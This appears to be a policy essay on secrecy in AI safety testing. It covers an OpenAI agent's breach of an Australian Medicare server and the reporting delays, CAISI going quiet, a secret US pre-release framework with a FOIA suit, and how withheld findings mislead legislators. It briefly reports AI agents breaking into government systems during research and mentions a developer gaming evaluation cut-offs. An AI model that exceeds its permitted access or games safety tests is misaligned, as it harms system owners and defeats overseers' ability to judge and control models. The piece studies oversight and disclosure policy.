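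The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. So the delay had three parts, with different causes:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Cause of the delay | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach | Closer monitoring of its agents |
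| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | A legal deadline for reporting |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 | Officials were slow to pass the warning on | A staffed contact point for urgent AI reports |

OpenAI was withholding a finding for only 29 of these 92 days. Australia would have heard by August 15 under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, or by August 27 under a 15-day deadline like California's. But those deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, so they wouldn't have shortened the first and longest delay. They also give companies a small incentive to discover incidents slowly. California's SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report, because nobody was hurt.

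The 29 days mattered outside Australia too. In August OpenAI was asking California for a stronger law, and the EU's AI Office was sending companies its first formal requests. Nothing public shows that OpenAI told California or the AI Office about the Medicare break-in. Officials who knew only about the Hugging Face break-in could have blamed it on one badly designed test, but a second break-in by another agent would have made that explanation much less likely.

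### What Australia plans to require

On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator. It would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government was already preparing national AI standards, so the breach probably mostly strengthened an existing plan. Two weeks after OpenAI's email, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) already described laws for 2027 that might require companies to report breaches.

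Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists six obligations under consideration. Companies would have to maintain security controls from development onwards, manage serious risks, notify the government rapidly of incidents, let independent evaluators test their models, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with revised standards. The government's review of the breach also recommended considering compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. That would be broader than SB 53's reporting duty. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have violated the proposed laws.

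According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese said the direct effects of the breach were "minor" but a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. This is a sensible way to use a small incident. An agent had got into a government server while doing ordinary research, and that is almost enough evidence to justify a duty to report such incidents.

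The review also suggested exploring a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The computer scientist Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to face criminal liability because he says the companies are too rich for fines to work. But the review also recommended protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, which conflicts with the suggested offence. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own old records, and a company that expected prosecution for what it found might not search. Legislators could reduce the conflict by counting a prompt report as evidence that a company took reasonable steps, and by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself.

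The Australian government also withheld findings when it published only the review's 18 recommendations in November, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. It has since published the full document, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. Members of parliament can read its chapters on reporting obligations and criminal offences before they vote on the legislation in 2027. The emails also became public because one senator, Fatima Payman, asked for them.

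### The American testing centre goes quiet

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, used to publish reports on what leading models could do. In June 2026 Hsiao, citing a newspaper account based on several unnamed sources, reported that the administration had told the centre to stop. The Associated Press confirmed in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

The administration has not publicly explained this decision in any detail. The most likely reason is national security. About a week before Hsiao's report, an executive order from President Trump had put the National Security Agency in charge of classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and officials may have thought that public reports from another agency would undermine those tests. But the usual arguments for secrecy rarely justify withholding every result, including results that show a model is harmless.

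The centre also became less independent. In the Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. One director was hired and fired within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public reason for his departure. The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre, now called CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

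Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A better-funded centre might run better tests but feel less free to report bad results. While it publishes nothing, people outside government have no good way to tell whether either has happened.

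Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. Bills on frontier models, including the FRONTIER Act, are pending, but none had become law by early December.

The Associated Press compares this with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results, and uses them to set national standards. Crash results are easier to publish than AI results because they don't help anyone cause a crash. But the British AI Security Institute has kept publishing results on American models. Its report on Mythos Preview gave success rates and explained the test's main weakness. Legislators can learn a lot from this information, and it gives attackers little help in carrying out any step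 of an attack.

American legislators can read the British reports, but they can't require the British institute to run a test or its staff to testify at a hearing. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the administration, because the American tests may now affect when an American company can release a model, while no British official uses the institute's tests to decide this. Companies therefore have more to gain from cheating on the American tests, which is a reason to keep the questions secret. But it is also more important for others to be able to check the results when a test can delay a product.

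### The secret framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework for pre-release model reviews by August 1, the deadline set in the June order. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified and that the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

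Smaller developers and those that release open models mostly had no such preview. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest companies. A developer whose model must pass a test before release benefits from knowing roughly what the test covers. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished.

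The nonprofit group Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). In the group's own account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says that frontier models should be rigorously tested, but objects that the administration set up the process without legislation and has not explained how it will decide which models to approve. California state senator Josh Becker gave a declaration supporting the suit.

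The government's first response was 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The AI critic Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed almost nothing besides the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part in the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for all of this. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It did so despite having reached an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

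The refusal came with an index that describes each record without revealing what is in it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index and the government's reasons:

| Records | Pages | Government's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, and the confidentiality of internal advice |
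| A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Confidentiality of internal and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies, naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This claim is most plausible for the framework, if it includes the classified thresholds. A list of trusted partners might also show attackers who has access to a powerful model. But the government says it is withholding those 46 pages mainly because the names come from companies' confidential customer lists, which is a commercial concern. The government could still publish how many partners there are and which industries they are in. The draft order raises no obvious security problem. Governments may reasonably keep their lawyers' advice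 private, but they can still say which statute they think allows them to act.

The Freedom of Information Act's national security exemption also covers only classified material. If Constantin was right in August that the framework was unclassified, officials must have classified all or part of it since then, or be relying on a classified passage within it. A judge could ask which is the case, but no court has yet ruled on the refusal.

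### What silence tells a legislator

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 50 of them dangerous, a company activates its safeguards for 40 dangerous models and 190 harmless ones. If it announces every activation, a model with no announcement has about a 1.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% across all the models.

If the company hides half of its activations at random, 115 more models join the silent group, and 20 of them are dangerous. Silence then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only to about 3.4%. If the company hides all of its activations, silence doesn't change that probability.

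| Activations hidden | Models without an announcement | Dangerous ones among them | Probability of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 770 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Half | 885 | 30 | 3.4% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

This can change which rule makes sense. The lighter rule from the earlier example was worth having at any probability above 2%. If every activation were disclosed, legislators could leave models with no reported activation alone, but if half are hidden, they should apply the lighter rule to all 885 such models, although 855 are harmless. Secrecy about dangerous models therefore subjects developers of harmless ones to more regulation.

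Hiding half of the announcements can destroy much more than half of their value. Suppose legislators can choose a rule for each model separately, and each rule's drawbacks and benefits are the same as before. With full disclosure, the best they can do is apply the stricter rule to the 230 announced models and no rule to the others, which is worth 370 units. With everything hidden, the best they can do is apply the lighter rule to every model, which is worth 300, so full disclosure adds 70 units. With half of the activations hidden, the best combination is worth 308, so nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of disclosure is lost. Other numbers would give a different loss.

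Companies probably wouldn't withhold findings at random, since many people who favour withholding would keep only the most alarming ones from the public. In an extreme version, the company hides activations for 90% of the dangerous models it catches and announces every activation for a harmless one. Then only four of 194 announcements concern a dangerous model, or 2.1%, while 46 of the 806 models without an announcement are dangerous, or 5.7%. Models without an announcement would therefore be more likely to be dangerous than models with one, and a legislator who didn't know about the policy would worry about the wrong models. No company could sort its models this accurately, but any policy of hiding the worst results would shift the percentages in this direction.

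It therefore matters whether people know that a source has stopped publishing. The public learned of the instruction to CAISI from unnamed sources. Someone who missed the story and was used to the centre publishing every alarming result might still take its silence as good news. On the numbers above, that person would put the danger at 1.3% when it was still 5%.

A government could easily avoid this mistake by listing every frontier model and saying whether its testers had examined the model and whether they were withholding the result. Officials would have to decide in advance to withhold a whole category, such as all results on pathogens, because withholding only bad results would reveal which models had them. Nobody could then infer a particular model's result from the list, but legislators would know only that a test took place.

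### Contesting a rule whose grounds are secret

People can accept a rule they disagree with if they know what it requires, who authorised it and why, and can challenge it before someone who didn't make it. Secrecy makes each of these harder, and how much harder depends on who is challenging the rule.

Regulated companies are in the best position to respond when findings are withheld, because they know their own models. But Anthropic could answer the order against Fable 5 only by finding out for itself what officials were worried about. A smaller company might have lacked the contacts to do that or the staff to run its own tests. The secret framework makes this inequality worse. The three companies that reviewed a draft know things about the government's process that an open-model developer can only guess at, and that developer can't easily dispute a threshold without knowing what it is.

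Officials could publish what kind of ability they test for and describe in words the level that worries them, while keeping the questions and cut-off scores secret. Keeping the scores secret is reasonable, because a company that knew the exact cut-off might train its model to score just below it.

*Courts* can review secret material to some extent, since American judges may read withheld records in private. But Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks access to documents, so if the group wins, the court will order their release without deciding whether the framework is lawful. Challenging the framework may be even harder, because it is officially voluntary. When OpenAI agreed to limit the release of GPT-5.6, it may not have received any formal decision that a court could overturn.

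Citizens are in the weakest position because they can't tell whether officials are being too strict or have seen something alarming and done nothing. Failing to act may be the more dangerous mistake. A company treated badly under a secret rule has lawyers and a reason to complain, but nobody has a similar reason to expose a rule that is too lenient. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that keeping the terms secret was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and leads to mistakes that openness could have prevented.

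Secret decisions can still be legitimate. Democracies let officials act on classified intelligence, and voters don't expect to see each agent's report before the government expels a spy. That is tolerable because a public law sets out who may decide and within what limits, and because somebody independent can look at the evidence. Keeping a test result secret under a public rule would be much easier to defend than keeping the rule itself secret, even if the rule were a good one. With AI in the United States, the public can read the executive order but lacks the framework's rules, an official statement of its legal basis and the names of those who benefit.

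### Is it enough to brief a few legislators?

Officials could tell a few senior members of Congress what the tests show and let them reassure or warn the others. This is far better than telling nobody, because those members could ask difficult questions and officials would know they might later be held to their answers. But the other members would still have to vote without seeing the evidence, and the few who had seen it couldn't ask an outside virologist whether it was sound.

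A small group can also miss a real disagreement, such as the 12 to 6 split among the government's biosecurity advisers over the bird flu manuscript. A legislator who privately consulted two of those 18 people at random would have had a 43% chance of picking two who supported publication, and might then have thought the experts agreed. With four advisers, the chance of hearing only from the majority was still 16%. Officials who choose which findings to present, or which members to brief, can make the picture more one-sided than a random choice would.

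Most of the people who have passed frontier AI laws are state legislators in California, New York and Illinois, and federal briefings wouldn't reach them either. Senator Becker can vote to amend SB 53 but has no right to see a classified federal finding that bears on it. Australian members of parliament have even less access, although the models they want to regulate are mostly American.

### Four partial remedies

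*Cleared committees* would make such briefings a right. A law could require officials to show every finding above a certain level to a committee with members from both parties and staff who understand the tests. The committee should also be able to question the testers directly. If CAISI's staff report to the White House, members who hear only from the White House can't tell whether somebody toned down a result before it reached them. But a committee that thinks officials are wrong can't explain to the public why. Its members may have to choose between keeping quiet about a danger and revealing a secret, and voters can't judge how well they chose.

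*Delayed publication* lets everyone see the finding eventually. A fixed date also makes officials more careful, because they know experts will soon be able to criticise their decisions. CERT/CC sets such a date for software flaws with its 45-day limit. In Australia, a delay in publishing the full review did little harm because parliament had not yet voted. But after the order against Fable 5, publishing after 45 days would have been useless because the controls lasted only 18 days. A finding about pathogens may stay dangerous for years, so officials would keep asking for extensions, and an outsider who hadn't seen the finding couldn't easily say when they should stop.

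The third option is *a public summary with a sealed annex*. Testers publish what they found and how confident they are, and put the hazardous details in the annex. This would give legislators most of what they need, and the British reports suggest that testers can write such summaries about cyberattacks without doing obvious harm. Legislators should specify the summary's minimum contents, including the comparison with existing tools, the number of participants and the range of uncertainty. Otherwise they might get something like the 132 redacted pages, which also counted as a partial release.

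Even a good list of contents leaves the writer a lot of freedom. In the invented trial that compared 100 people using a model with 100 using only the internet, suppose the measured gain was 19 percentage points and the threshold was 20. The writer could truthfully state in the summary that the model "did not reach the threshold", even though the annex would show that the true gain could easily be above 20. Readers would need the measured gain and its range to notice this, and they would still have to trust that the testers hadn't run two other trials with worse results.

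*Independent auditors* with access to the annex could check for that by confirming that the summary was fair and left out no relevant test, and that the redactions were necessary. They would need protection from the people they audit. A government that can fire the head of its testing centre within days could also withdraw an auditor's security clearance, so auditors should have fixed terms and funding that officials can't easily cut. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute carry out independent assessments of models, but the institute is part of a government department, so it is independent of companies and not of ministers. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled people would come from. Many of the best candidates work for the companies, or recently did, and a cleared auditor who hopes to return to one may not be very independent.

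Auditors also can't decide how much risk is acceptable. They could confirm that a model raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points and that officials described the trial honestly. Whether that increase justifies keeping the model from millions of law-abiding users is a political judgement, which legislators and voters can't make without knowing the number.
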